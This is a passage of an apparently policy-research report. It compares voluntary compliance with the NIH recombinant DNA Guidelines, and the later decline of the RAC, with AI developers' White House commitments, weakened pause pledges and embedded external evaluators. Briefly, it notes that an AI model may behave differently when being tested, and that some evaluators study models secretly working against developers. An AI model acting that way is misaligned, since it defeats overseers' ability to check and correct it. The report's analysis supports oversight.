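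Companies worried that whatever they told the NIH might reach competitors, because anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. Disclosure also put patents at risk. The Department of Commerce explained in *Questions and Answers Regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* that the government's release of an invention's description could count as publication. That would rule out a patent in most foreign countries and leave the inventor one year to apply in the United States.

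In January 1977 the Department offered to examine inventors' patent applications up to six months faster if they certified that they were following the Guidelines. They could leave out any steps that would cause them to lose secrets or patent rights. The Department did not ask for full compliance because it expected almost every inventor to refuse.

Part VI let a company show its records to a government information officer before formally submitting them. If the officer thought the law would require their release, the company got them back. The RAC also discussed companies' applications in closed sessions. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that a company could use these protections to withhold information that mattered for safety. Some RAC members objected to closed sessions and stayed away, so the committee lost their expertise.

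A company needed individual approval to grow more than 10 litres of engineered bacteria, since this was roughly the point where laboratory research became industrial production. It had to satisfy the NIH that it had characterized the DNA thoroughly and that the DNA contained no harmful sequences. It had to seek approval again each time it scaled up.

At first, companies had to describe their equipment in their applications. From September 1980 they only had to name the containment level they would use, and each company's own committee decided whether its plant met that level. RAC members could visit plants, but only to gather information. The RAC had no expert in industrial fermentation until January 1981, more than a year after it began judging these applications. Patricia King, a lawyer on the RAC, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds" because the RAC appeared to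 be approving projects it had no authority over.

### Why companies joined

Companies wanted to avoid a law. The bills of 1977 had failed, but openly ignoring the Guidelines would have given legislators a reason to try again. Companies also feared lawsuits, and a record of following the Guidelines would help their defense.

Compliance was compulsory for some companies, because they were in places that had made the Guidelines law. In 1987, 18 of 56 company committee chairs told government auditors that their company was required to comply.

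Compliance was also fairly cheap. Drug companies already had to keep their fermentation tanks free of contamination, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought the NIH's recommendations for large-scale work required similar measures. The public debate started before most companies had invested heavily, so they could design their plants around the rules and avoid expensive alterations.

The Office was less confident about companies that had not yet entered the field. They would not have lived through the years when legislation seemed inevitable, and they would be trying to catch up with established rivals, so they might be tempted to take shortcuts.

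### What the auditors found in 1987

The best evidence on compliance comes from *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987), a study by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. In May 1987 the office sent a confidential questionnaire to the chairs of all 312 biosafety committees registered with the NIH, and 261 replied. Of these, 205 worked for public-sector institutions, mostly universities that had to follow the Guidelines, and 56 worked for companies.

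The auditors estimated that only about half of the companies doing recombinant DNA research had registered a committee, but the share could have been well below half. Their estimate implies a total of about 128 companies, since 64 had registered, whereas a count for Congress in 1988 found 403 specialist biotechnology companies. Many of the 403 may not have used recombinant DNA.

Companies that had registered generally reported following the rules more closely than the public institutions did.

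| What the committee chairs reported | Public institutions | Registered companies |
|---|---|---|
| Had an emergency plan for laboratory accidents | 41% | 73% |
| Monitored the health of laboratory staff | 30% | 66% |
| Had containment rules stricter than the NIH's | 20% | 50% |
| Provided safety training | 92% | 98% |
| Thought research needing review might be going on without the committee's knowledge | 35% | 26% |
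| Announced committee meetings to the public | 9% | 0% |

The companies did worse on openness, though the Guidelines encouraged public meetings rather than requiring them. But the companies' committees were more active. A quarter of the public institutions' committees had not held a full meeting about recombinant DNA in the previous two years, compared with 9 per cent of the companies' committees.

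Companies that faced no federal penalty did better on most measures than universities that could lose their grants. This suggests that companies do not ignore every rule they can break without punishment. But the chairs were describing their own committees, and the auditors did not inspect the laboratories to check.

### Why the companies looked so good

Most of the companies in the survey had chosen to register, while the universities had to. A university with little interest in safety still needed a committee if it took NIH money, and its poor performance lowered the average for public institutions. The survey left out companies that cared little about safety and chose not to register.

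If half of the companies had registered and 73 per cent of those had emergency plans, the share for the whole industry could have been anywhere from about 37 per cent, if no unregistered company had a plan, to about 87 per cent, if all of them did. The universities' share was 41 per cent, so the survey doesn't show whether companies in general were more careful than universities.

We also can't tell from it how much the scheme changed the companies that joined. Thirty-six companies with registered committees monitored the health of staff who worked with recombinant DNA, but about four-fifths of these programmes also covered other staff. Drug companies have many other reasons to monitor workers' health, and most of these programmes might have existed without the Guidelines.

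The rules had also become easy to follow. By 1987 only about 16 per cent of the research covered by the 1976 Guidelines still needed a committee's approval before it began. Among committee chairs, 98 per cent at companies and 93 per cent at public institutions said their committees rarely or never refused a proposal. The companies were therefore complying with a rule that rarely stopped them from doing what they wanted. This leniency may have been sensible, since most of the research had turned out to be safe.

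### What happened when rules caused delay

Rules were a more serious obstacle when people risked losing a discovery or a product by waiting. In the best-known cases, one laboratory broke the NIH's rules, a company legally avoided them, and two experimenters ignored the requirement for federal approval.

#### The uncertified plasmid in San Francisco

San Francisco researchers in the race for the insulin gene used a plasmid that the RAC had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. They said they had misunderstood the approval process. They destroyed the material, repeated the work with a certified plasmid, and published their results in June 1977. *Science* reported the breach in September.

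The case suggests that competition can weaken compliance even when a penalty exists, but it does not show that companies are worse at complying, because the team worked at a university. A 1978 Senate report concluded that most researchers had followed the Guidelines but others had "substituted their own judgments of safety for those of NIH".

By 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment knew of three violations nationwide, none of which had endangered anyone. The NIH had accepted that the first two resulted from misunderstandings and was still investigating the third. The Office pointed out that such a low number could mean either that nearly everyone complied or that violations went unreported.

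#### Genentech's synthetic genes

Genentech was in the same race for insulin and broke no rules. The 1976 Guidelines required very strict containment for genes taken from human cells. Genentech and its partners at the City of Hope, a research hospital near Los Angeles, instead built the genes from laboratory chemicals, and the strictest rules did not apply to DNA made this way. They produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978. Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard, which planned to copy the natural human gene, had to travel to a high-containment laboratory in England to try.

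A good safety argument supported Genentech's method. Regulators feared that DNA taken from human cells might include unknown viruses or other harmful sequences, whereas chemists knew exactly what they had put into a synthetic gene. Using a synthetic gene let Genentech avoid the burden of the rule without creating the danger the rule was meant to prevent.

Companies choose methods partly for speed, and the fastest lawful method may not be the safest. A company would count as fully compliant in a survey whether or not it chose the safest method, so regulators also need to ask whether a rule still covers the danger after companies have adapted to it.

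#### The trees on the roof in Oakland

Advanced Genetic Sciences, a California company, was developing engineered bacteria to reduce frost damage on crops. In February 1985 it injected the bacteria into trees on the roof of its Oakland building without the EPA's permission. The company argued that bacteria sealed under the bark had not been released into the environment. The EPA learned of the test a year later, after granting the company a permit for a field trial. It suspended the permit and fined the company $20,000, an amount it later reduced.

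This case is weak evidence about the NIH's voluntary scheme, since the company had evaded a legal requirement. But it is a reason not to assume that companies will be careful when they expect approval to take a long time. Companies were not alone in behaving this way. In June 1987 Gary Strobel, a professor at Montana State University, injected genetically altered bacteria into 14 elm trees to test a treatment for Dutch elm disease, although an EPA official had already told him that he needed approval. He said he had not wanted the review to interfere with his schedule, and at first he called the experiment an act of "civil disobedience".

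The university's biosafety committee concluded that the bacteria probably contained no recombinant DNA. If so, the NIH Guidelines did not cover the test, but the EPA's rules still did. Strobel received a reprimand, and the EPA required him to have a co-sponsor and his committee's approval for future applications.

The Montana case also shows a weakness in the 1987 survey. The chair of Strobel's committee did not know what Strobel was planning, so he told the auditors that he expected no proposals for outdoor releases in the next two years. The auditors found the same problem elsewhere. In 1984, researchers at 25 universities had been considering outdoor releases within five years, but in 1987 the chairs at 16 of those universities had neither reviewed any such proposal nor expected to. Committees, including those at companies, could report only what researchers told them.

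### What AI companies did after their White House promises

The promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023 came with even less checking than the NIH's scheme. The companies did not have to register anything, and nobody monitored what they did. To look for evidence that the companies had acted on them, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had arranged for outsiders to test its models. They answered the questions for 16 companies: the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

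A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, had the six highest scores. Companies that signed early generally did better than those that signed late.

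This pattern is ambiguous in the same way as the biotechnology survey. Companies that already had safety teams may have been quicker to sign commitments and join industry bodies, in which case they might have scored well even if they had promised nothing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell what the companies changed as a result.

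Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The average score was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may have strong defences and a good reason not to describe them, and some of the signatories developed few models of their own. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders cannot check whether companies keep their promises than that companies broke them.

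The commitments were not very strict either. The first seven companies' promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any already released, so a company that was behind its rivals could keep these promises by doing nothing. The government later changed the wording for new signatories to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best one. Other promises were too vague to break, such as the one to empower "trust and safety teams".

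### How developers weakened their pledges to pause

Frontier safety frameworks are more specific than the White House commitments. In them, several developers promised to stop developing a model if it became too dangerous for their safeguards, a promise that could be very expensive to keep. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such pledges.

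Anthropic had been willing to pause even if nobody else did. In version 3.0 of its framework, it promised only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors were doing. In April 2025, OpenAI had reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. According to the index, Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta had also retreated from its own.

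There is a serious argument for making a pause depend on what competitors do, because if a careful developer stops while a careless one continues, the careful one loses its influence and the dangerous model may appear anyway. But if every developer adopts this condition, each can cite the others as a reason to continue. One reviewer for the index thought these conditions encouraged a race to the bottom.

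None of these changes necessarily broke a rule, because developers are free to rewrite their own frameworks. The changes are harder to reconcile with what the companies promised in Seoul. They said they would not go ahead with a model if its risks were intolerable, and they made no exception for competition. But each company decides for itself what level of risk is intolerable, so it can avoid breaking the promise by raising that level.

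Seven outside experts graded nine developers for the index, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades warrant some caution because the Future of Life Institute had to assume that companies' official reports were true, and only five of the nine answered its questionnaire.

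The panel was not neutral either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for action against catastrophic risks from AI and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that let customers download their models and add their own safeguards. These objections cast more doubt on the grades than on the finding about pauses, which readers can check by comparing old and new versions of the frameworks.

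### The effect of expected laws

Biotechnology companies followed the Guidelines partly to keep Congress from passing a law. AI developers have faced similar pressure but have still weakened their most demanding promises. The index found that developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, even though they had loosened their pledges to pause.

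California's law may help explain the combination, because it penalizes developers for not following frameworks whose contents they mostly choose. This gives developers a reason to describe their procedures in detail and to avoid any promise they might not want to keep. In biotechnology the NIH wrote the rules, so a company could not reduce its legal risk by rewriting them.

Stronger laws might remove that option. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three proposals in Congress that would create a new regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models. If these proposals have the same effect as the 1977 bills, developers may tighten their own rules in the hope of making legislation seem unnecessary. The biotechnology companies had little to lose by doing so, but an AI developer that restored a promise to pause even if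 its competitors did not might have to give up its lead.

### Participation, compliance and strictness compared

| | NIH scheme for companies, 1987 | White House AI commitments, end of 2024 | Frontier safety frameworks, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | About half of the companies doing the research, by an uncertain estimate | 16 companies, including most of the leading American developers | Five of the nine developers in the index had published one |
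| Compliance | High among registered companies, by their own account | An average of 53 per cent on public evidence | No comparable measure of whether developers follow them |
| Strictness | Low by then, after the NIH had exempted most research | Mostly low, with vague wording and narrow coverage | Falling on pauses, though some frameworks cover more dangers than before |

A respectable number of AI developers have signed voluntary safety commitments, but fewer have kept them. Mistral and Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments, which required them to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. The index found that neither had done so by June 2026, a failure to comply that outsiders could see without an inspection. Two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, had no published framework either.

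Among developers that have frameworks, compliance is the hardest of the three to judge. Thresholds are rarely numerical, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a model has crossed one. It can also be unclear who has to act. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety advisory group, and the reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a release decision.

Safety rules became less strict in both industries, but for different reasons. The NIH relaxed its rules after publishing proposals and hearing objections, and after research suggested the main danger was smaller than it had seemed. AI developers loosened their pledges on their own authority while their models were becoming more capable. A developer that rewrites a rule before it applies will never break it, so a high compliance score could hide a worrying weakening of the rules.

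### What data would settle the matter

For biotechnology, the most useful missing evidence concerns the companies that never registered. Their accident logs, safety plans and inspection reports would show whether they were careless or had decided that registration was not worth the trouble. Records from before and after companies joined would show whether the scheme changed their behaviour. Many of the companies have since closed or merged, so much of this evidence may no longer exist.

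Equivalent data can still be collected for AI. Measuring participation requires a list of every company whose models reach a given level of ability, including those that have promised nothing. Measuring compliance requires a dated record of each dangerous-capability test, its result, the threshold that applied and what the developer did next. Someone outside the company must be able to check that record. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, who could gather such records if developers give them enough access.

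An auditor could measure strictness by scoring each developer against both the framework it had when it began training a model and the one it had at release. Any difference between the two scores would show how far the developer had changed the rules.

Even complete records might not show how an AI model normally behaves, because the model may behave differently when it is being tested. A developer could therefore run every test it promised and still get a misleading answer. The biotechnology auditors did not face this problem, since they could have checked an emergency plan by reading it. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve it.

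The most informative records would come from models that crossed a threshold when the required safeguard was expensive. If a developer delayed such a model and lost customers to a rival, that would be good evidence that it keeps its rules. When the safeguard is cheap, a developer that follows only convenient rules would behave the same way as a conscientious one.

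## How the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee lost authority, and what that means for AI advisers

Outside auditors need an AI developer's permission to check its records, and their findings matter only if someone has to respond. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), biotechnology's longest test of such an arrangement, advised the NIH for 45 years. For part of that time, scientists with NIH funding could not start certain experiments until the RAC had reviewed them. By 2019 it no longer reviewed experiments, and most of its work had passed to agencies with legal powers.

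### A broader committee with borrowed powers

In December 1978, the NIH added lawyers, ethicists and public health specialists to the RAC as voting members. The committee could still only make recommendations, and NIH officials made the decisions.

The wider membership mattered most when the committee's members disagreed. In 1984 researchers at a military medical school wanted to copy a toxin gene from a dysentery bacterium at P2 containment instead of P4, the strictest level. The RAC voted in favour by 9 to 5, with 4 abstentions. But the official the RAC then reported to generally declined to act on split votes (Budiansky, 1984, *Watch on human experiments*). A minority could therefore often block a change, even though scientists and physicians still dominated the committee.

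Companies brought proposals to the RAC voluntarily, and the RAC discussed their trade secrets in closed sessions. That arrangement was fragile because the RAC was a public committee, and federal law required it to justify closing a meeting.

### The lawsuits over outdoor releases

In 1983 the NIH followed the RAC's advice and approved a field test by Steven Lindow, a plant scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Lindow had removed a gene from a common bacterium that helps ice form on leaves. He hoped the altered bacteria would crowd out the normal ones and protect crops from frost.

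Jeremy Rifkin, the biotechnology critic, sued to stop the test. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions, and Rifkin argued that the NIH had not done so properly. He did not have to prove that the bacteria were dangerous. In May 1984 Judge John Sirica agreed with Rifkin, blocked the Berkeley test, and barred the NIH from approving any other outdoor release. In February 1985 an appeals court upheld the order against the Berkeley test but lifted the ban on other approvals.

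Earlier in 1984, Rifkin had also won a court order against a closed RAC session. The session concerned a separate frost test planned by Advanced Genetic Sciences, the company that later injected trees on its Oakland roof. Some RAC members had already pushed to open as much of the discussion as possible. The court told the committee to delay the session until it had given proper public notice and explained why any part had to be private.

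The rulings made the RAC less useful to companies. A Berkeley scientist needed the NIH's approval and had to wait for the courts, while a company could go directly to the EPA for a permit that carried legal force. Lindow and Advanced Genetic Sciences both ran their tests in the spring of 1987, with the EPA's permission.

Budiansky reported that the FDA and the USDA strongly supported the RAC's role in outdoor releases and industrial work, and that the EPA wanted the RAC to continue until the EPA's own rules were ready. But in a report for Representative Albert Gore's subcommittee, congressional staff questioned whether the RAC had the expertise or the staff to handle many company proposals. The 1986 framework then confirmed that other agencies would review products. Morgan's *Biotech Panel Wrestles With Oversight Role* described a committee whose original charter no longer fitted the technology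 it oversaw.

### How gene therapy gave the RAC new work

Gene therapy puts a gene into a patient's cells to treat a disease. In 1984 the RAC voted overwhelmingly to review every such proposal, largely because a presidential commission on bioethics had closed the year before and no other group was following the subject. But the FDA decided that same year to regulate gene therapy products, according to a timeline in the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014), so the two bodies' work overlapped from the start.

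In 1988 the RAC approved a clinical study for the first time, amid a dispute over the researchers' reluctance to provide safety information. The study used a gene only as a marker for tracking cells. In 1990 doctors began the first approved attempt at gene therapy, on a child with a severe immune deficiency. The NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) describes how the agency then reduced the RAC's role in stages.

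| Year | How the NIH reviewed gene therapy trials |
|---|---|
| 1990 | A specialist subcommittee and the full RAC reviewed every trial before the NIH director approved it |
| 1992 | The NIH merged the subcommittee into the RAC |
| 1993 | RAC members could review treatments for single patients in writing, between meetings |
| 1994 | A few members could review familiar, low-risk types of trial in writing |
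| 1995 | Trials with no new delivery method or target disease skipped the RAC and needed only the FDA's approval |

The last step was part of an agreement under which the FDA took over the review of trials and the two agencies decided together which trials the RAC should discuss in public.

### The letters that saved the committee

In July 1996 the NIH director, Harold Varmus, proposed to abolish the RAC and leave all approvals to the FDA. A panel of six to ten people would replace the RAC, and the NIH would hold occasional conferences on gene therapy policy. The NIH received 71 written comments and tallied the views by group.

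| Group | Abolish the RAC (for–against) | End its approval of trials (for–against) |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 8–4 | 11–0 |
| Academia | 5–15 | 7–7 |
| Current and former RAC members | 3–10 | 4–5 |
| Ethicists | 1–5 | 2–4 |
| Patient groups | 0–6 | 0–2 |
| Consumer groups | 0–4 | 0–4 |
| All comments | 20–41 | 23–24 |

The NIH seems to have counted some comments under more than one group, since the groups add up to more than the totals. Even so, most commenters wanted to keep the committee as a place for public debate. They split almost evenly on its power of approval, which no industry comment defended.

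Varmus kept the RAC but cut it from 25 members to 15 and went ahead with removing its power. He argued that the FDA already had the legal authority to approve trials. He also worried that people took the NIH's safety approval as a scientific endorsement of early trials, some of which were poorly designed. Opponents replied that the FDA did not routinely consider moral questions and would be free to ignore the RAC.

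The committee wanted at least to know what became of its advice. In December 1996 it rejected, by 7 votes to 3 with 4 abstentions, a motion to ask the FDA to report how it had used the RAC's advice on each trial. The NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1997) records that the committee instead voted 12 to 1 to require researchers to report in writing how they had responded to the advice and what changes the FDA had required. Under the final rules of October 1997, the RAC could no longer stop trials, but it could choose unusual ones for public discussion and send its advice to the people running them.

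### What the NIH had not heard before Jesse Gelsinger died

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and controlled an inherited liver disorder with drugs and a strict diet. In September 1999 he volunteered for a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where doctors infused him with a weakened cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. He died four days later of a massive immune reaction.

The RAC had reviewed this trial in 1995, when it still had the power to approve trials. Members disliked the plan to infuse the virus directly into the liver's blood supply, and the researchers agreed to use a vein elsewhere in the body. The FDA later asked for the liver route, and nobody told the RAC.

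Federal investigators found that the Pennsylvania team had not promptly reported serious liver reactions in earlier volunteers. James Wilson, who ran the university's gene therapy institute, owned shares in Genovo, a company he had founded that helped pay for the institute's research.

After the death, the NIH asked researchers who used similar viruses to send in their records. They reported 691 serious adverse events, such as deaths and hospital stays. The NIH had received only 39 of these reports on time, or less than 6 per cent, so the RAC had been discussing the safety of these trials without most of the evidence. The 691 events are not a measure of how much harm gene therapy did, because many of the patients were already very ill and the reporting rules covered events with other causes.

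Researchers still had to report to the NIH after the 1997 changes, so the RAC's loss of approval power cannot fully explain their failure to do so. They may have found the duty easier to neglect once the NIH could no longer refuse their next trial. But many had sent the reports to the FDA, which kept them confidential, and may have thought that was enough.

### The industry's argument for confidentiality

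In December 2000 the NIH proposed to make all reports of serious adverse events public and to stop treating any as trade secrets. The Biotechnology Industry Organization, the companies' trade association, objected in comments published as *Recombinant DNA Research*.

The association argued that no gene therapy company yet had a product to sell, so investors were paying for research in the hope of future revenue. If competitors could read a company's early results, investors might stop paying. It quoted the NIH's own recent court brief, which said that companies take such risks only if their confidential information is safe. It also argued that Congress had made the NIH a research agency and the FDA a regulator, and that two sets of reports with different definitions and deadlines confused everyone.

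The association had a fair complaint about the reach of the NIH's rules. By 2000 companies needed hospitals to run their trials, and most suitable hospitals took NIH money. As a result, a funding condition that once hadn't applied to companies now covered nearly all of them, though Congress had never voted to extend it.

The association suggested instead that a group of government employees study the raw reports in private. Such a group might well have noticed a dangerous pattern across several companies' trials. But the FDA had already kept many of the reports confidential before September 1999, and neither volunteers nor rival research teams could learn from them. In 2004 the NIH and the FDA opened a public database of gene therapy trials.

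### Why the RAC lost its powers

The Institute of Medicine concluded in 2014 that most gene therapy trials no longer needed review by the RAC. It recommended that the committee examine a trial only if other bodies could not assess it adequately and it involved something new, such as an untried delivery method. The NIH accepted this, and in 2019 it ended all RAC review of individual trials on the grounds that the FDA and local committees already did the work. It renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee and asked it to advise on emerging biotechnology in general.

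The best explanation for the committee's loss of approval power is that it duplicated the FDA's work. The FDA could legally stop any trial, including a company's, while the NIH could only threaten to withdraw funds. In January 2000, for example, the FDA halted all the Pennsylvania institute's gene therapy trials. But the committee duplicated the FDA's work only on safety. It also held regular public debates about whether trials were ethical, which the FDA did not, and this is why so many people wanted to keep it.

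The exemptions of 1993 to 1995 came about because the work had become routine. The NIH first relaxed its review of the kinds of trial the RAC had seen many times. The exemption of K-12 was similar, but it rested on better evidence. A committee that receives 39 of 691 reports can't tell whether a type of trial has become routine.

The evidence that commercial pressure weakened the RAC comes mainly from the 1996 comments and the fight over confidentiality. Industry was the only group that supported abolishing the RAC by a clear margin, and it fought hardest against publishing trial data. But the RAC's first big loss of authority, over outdoor releases, began with a lawsuit from the industry's best-known critic. The companies also did not think the 1997 compromise had given them what they wanted. In 2001 the trade association complained that it had left the RAC's review process intact and ended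 its approval only "technically".

Commercial pressure therefore did more to limit what the RAC could make public than to decide whether it could approve research. For AI, it matters more that the RAC duplicated the FDA's work. When the RAC lost its power to stop a trial, the FDA, a stronger body, already had the same power. If an outside evaluator loses influence over an American AI developer, no equivalent of the FDA can take over, because Congress has not created one.

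### Four tests of an adviser's credibility

| Test | What to ask | How the RAC did |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Who chooses the advisers, and who pays them? | The health secretary or a deputy appointed the members, and public money supported the committee, but members' company ties were confidential |
| Access | Can they see evidence that the developer would rather keep private? | The NIH did not receive most reports of serious adverse events on time |
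| Publication | Can they tell the public what they find? | It met in public, apart from some discussions of company secrets |
| Power to stop work | Can they, or somebody who must listen to them, halt something dangerous? | NIH-funded gene therapy trials needed its review and the NIH's approval, but that ended in 1997 |

An adviser that passes one test can still be of limited use if it fails another. After 1997, for example, the RAC could speak freely about trials but had too little information to give the most useful advice.

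### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

For several years, AI developers have hired or invited outside evaluators, usually to test a model shortly before its release. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI.

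Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had begun work on these terms. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models.

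The terms differ between the companies and even between evaluators at the same company.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, on a continuing basis | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
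| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say | One report, with no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for some sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
| Explaining the limits | Can disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Can report refused requests and the effect of redactions |

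OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. A short delay is reasonable if a report describes a security weakness that OpenAI needs time to fix, but a long one could make a warning useless, since a company may release several models in a year. Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's reports should rule out an indefinite delay, which would have the same effect as a veto.

#### Access

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the group's access is not comparable to an employee's, and that OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four groups could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's evaluators also need to involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation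 with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Within weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were disputing the assessment's scope. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching any firm conclusion (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Apollo's ability to complain in public counts slightly in favour of the arrangement. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) had described the right to explain the limits of Apollo's work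 as essential.

#### Publication

Anthropic and OpenAI sought a large say over what evaluators could publish because they feared that trade secrets would reach rivals, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Amodei had already said in public that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". Both developers ended up with less control than they wanted, at least over METR. Anthropic still approves the reports of its newer evaluators, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), so METR's freedom is an exception.

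METR has used that freedom to criticize Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". In November, METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

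METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers could not check most of the report's reasoning. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers move faster. Gene therapy companies made a similar argument about competitors, but Anthropic's also concerns safety, since speeding up a careless rival could be dangerous. Without seeing the material, readers can't tell whether Anthropic withheld it to protect the public or to protect its lead.

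The ban on publishing Transluce's findings about internal models is a more serious restriction, because developers use their newest models inside the company before releasing them, and a model can cause harm there too. The RAC debated unusual gene therapy trials in public before the first patient received treatment, whereas Transluce can tell the public only about models that OpenAI has already released.

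#### Independence

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI supplies computing power and office space and must approve the staff who come in. Accenture, a consulting firm that evaluates Anthropic's models, is less financially independent because Anthropic is paying it. Anthropic expects each company to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

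In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work for OpenAI than an audit. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an evaluator that a developer might buy has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

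Unpaid evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. He doubts that METR would meet the independence standards that accountants must follow. According to Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the evaluators' own standard does not cover recent employment at a developer or a pending job offer, and it can't remove the fear that an evaluator won't be invited back after a harsh report. OpenAI's terms do include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which may solve part of the problem.

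RAC members also had undisclosed company ties, but no company could end the committee's work by withdrawing an invitation. Gyges argues that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it. This is the main flaw in Amodei's comparison with banking, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

### Whether internal safety boards can stop a model

None of these evaluators can halt a training run or a release. If anyone inside a developer can do so against its managers' wishes, it is usually a board or committee.

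The clearest example is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Under OpenAI's agreements with state officials, the committee can hold back a model. It will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings, and evaluators can bring it disputes about access. On paper, the committee has both full information and the power to act on it, a combination the RAC lacked after 1997. But the foundation's large stake in OpenAI gives the committee a conflict of interest.

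Anthropic relies on a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. The trustees can replace directors who neglect safety, but this is a slow way to deal with a dangerous model, and they can't block one directly. Committees of a developer's own staff are weaker still, because the company's leaders may be able to overrule them, as they can at OpenAI.

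The public also needs to know what a board did with the advice it received. The RAC voted to make researchers report how they had responded to its recommendations. OpenAI's committee could similarly publish a response to Transluce's findings that covers any it decided not to act on. The first opportunity will come around the middle of January 2027, when Transluce's six weeks end.

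## Whether industry captured US regulation of engineered crops

Companies developing engineered crops dealt directly with the USDA, the EPA and the FDA. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee never decided what companies could sell. Opponents of these crops say that industry captured the agencies and got rules too weak to protect the public. Some supporters also say that industry captured the agencies, but they argue that the biggest companies got rules so heavy that smaller rivals could not afford to comply. People now make both charges about AI developers.

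### How to test a claim of capture

Regulatory capture is regulation that serves the regulated industry, or its leading firms, instead of the public. A company can also welcome a rule that is good for everyone, so its approval proves little. A convincing case for capture has to answer three questions:

- Whose preferences did the rule match, and which companies lost by it?
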